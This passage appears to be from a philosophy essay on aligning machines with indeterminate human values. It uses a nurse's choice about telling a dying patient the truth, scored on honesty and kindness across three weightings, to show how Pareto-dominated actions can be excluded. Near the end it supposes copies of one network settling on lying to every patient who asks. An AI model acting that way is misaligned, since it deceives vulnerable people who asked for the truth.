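A machine could be misaligned with what people want even if there is no single correct account of what that is. The nurse's patient, for example, has asked whether he is dying. Suppose there are four things she could do, and we score each out of 10 for honesty and kindness. She has never decided how much honesty matters relative to kindness. Three weightings fit what she says and does about equally well, and nothing makes one of them correct. The first counts honesty three times and kindness once, the second counts both twice, and the third counts honesty once and kindness three times.

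| Action | Honesty | Kindness | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him everything at once | 10 | 3 | **33** | 26 | 19 |
| Tell him as much as he asks to know | 7 | 7 | 28 | **28** | 28 |
| Tell him a comforting lie | 2 | 10 | 16 | 24 | **32** |
| Walk away without answering | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Each of the first three actions is best on one weighting, so no fact makes any of them best overall. But walking away is worst on all three weightings. Two of the other actions beat it on both honesty and kindness, so it can't be best on any weighting that counts both in favour of an action. A machine that walked away would be acting against her values, however unsettled they are.

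Spizzirri objects to methods of this kind. The first three actions form a Pareto frontier, meaning none can be improved upon in one respect without a loss in another. A machine still has to pick one. Spizzirri says it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which would be impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions.

For a single patient, an arbitrary choice among the three seems acceptable, and the nurse may well be choosing that way herself. The machine could also pick the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Telling him as much as he asks falls at most 5 points short of the best score on any weighting, compared with 13 for telling him everything and 17 for lying. Adopting that rule is a further value judgement, as Spizzirri would point out, but a cautious person might accept it. The machine needs to ask only when the weightings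 disagree and the matter is important.

Arbitrary choices become more serious when one system makes all of them. Nurses will answer dying patients in different ways, but if copies of one network happen to settle on lying, every patient who asks them will be lied to, even though nobody decided this.

The table also depends on our knowing which weightings to allow. If we allowed every reward function that fits the nurse's behaviour, we would have to include the one that reverses all her values. Walking away would be best under that one, so nothing would be ruled out. An indefinite target can therefore exclude something only if we make the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. People share enough of these assumptions to agree that the nurse doesn't want her patients to suffer, even though they can't agree on how much she should tell her patients.
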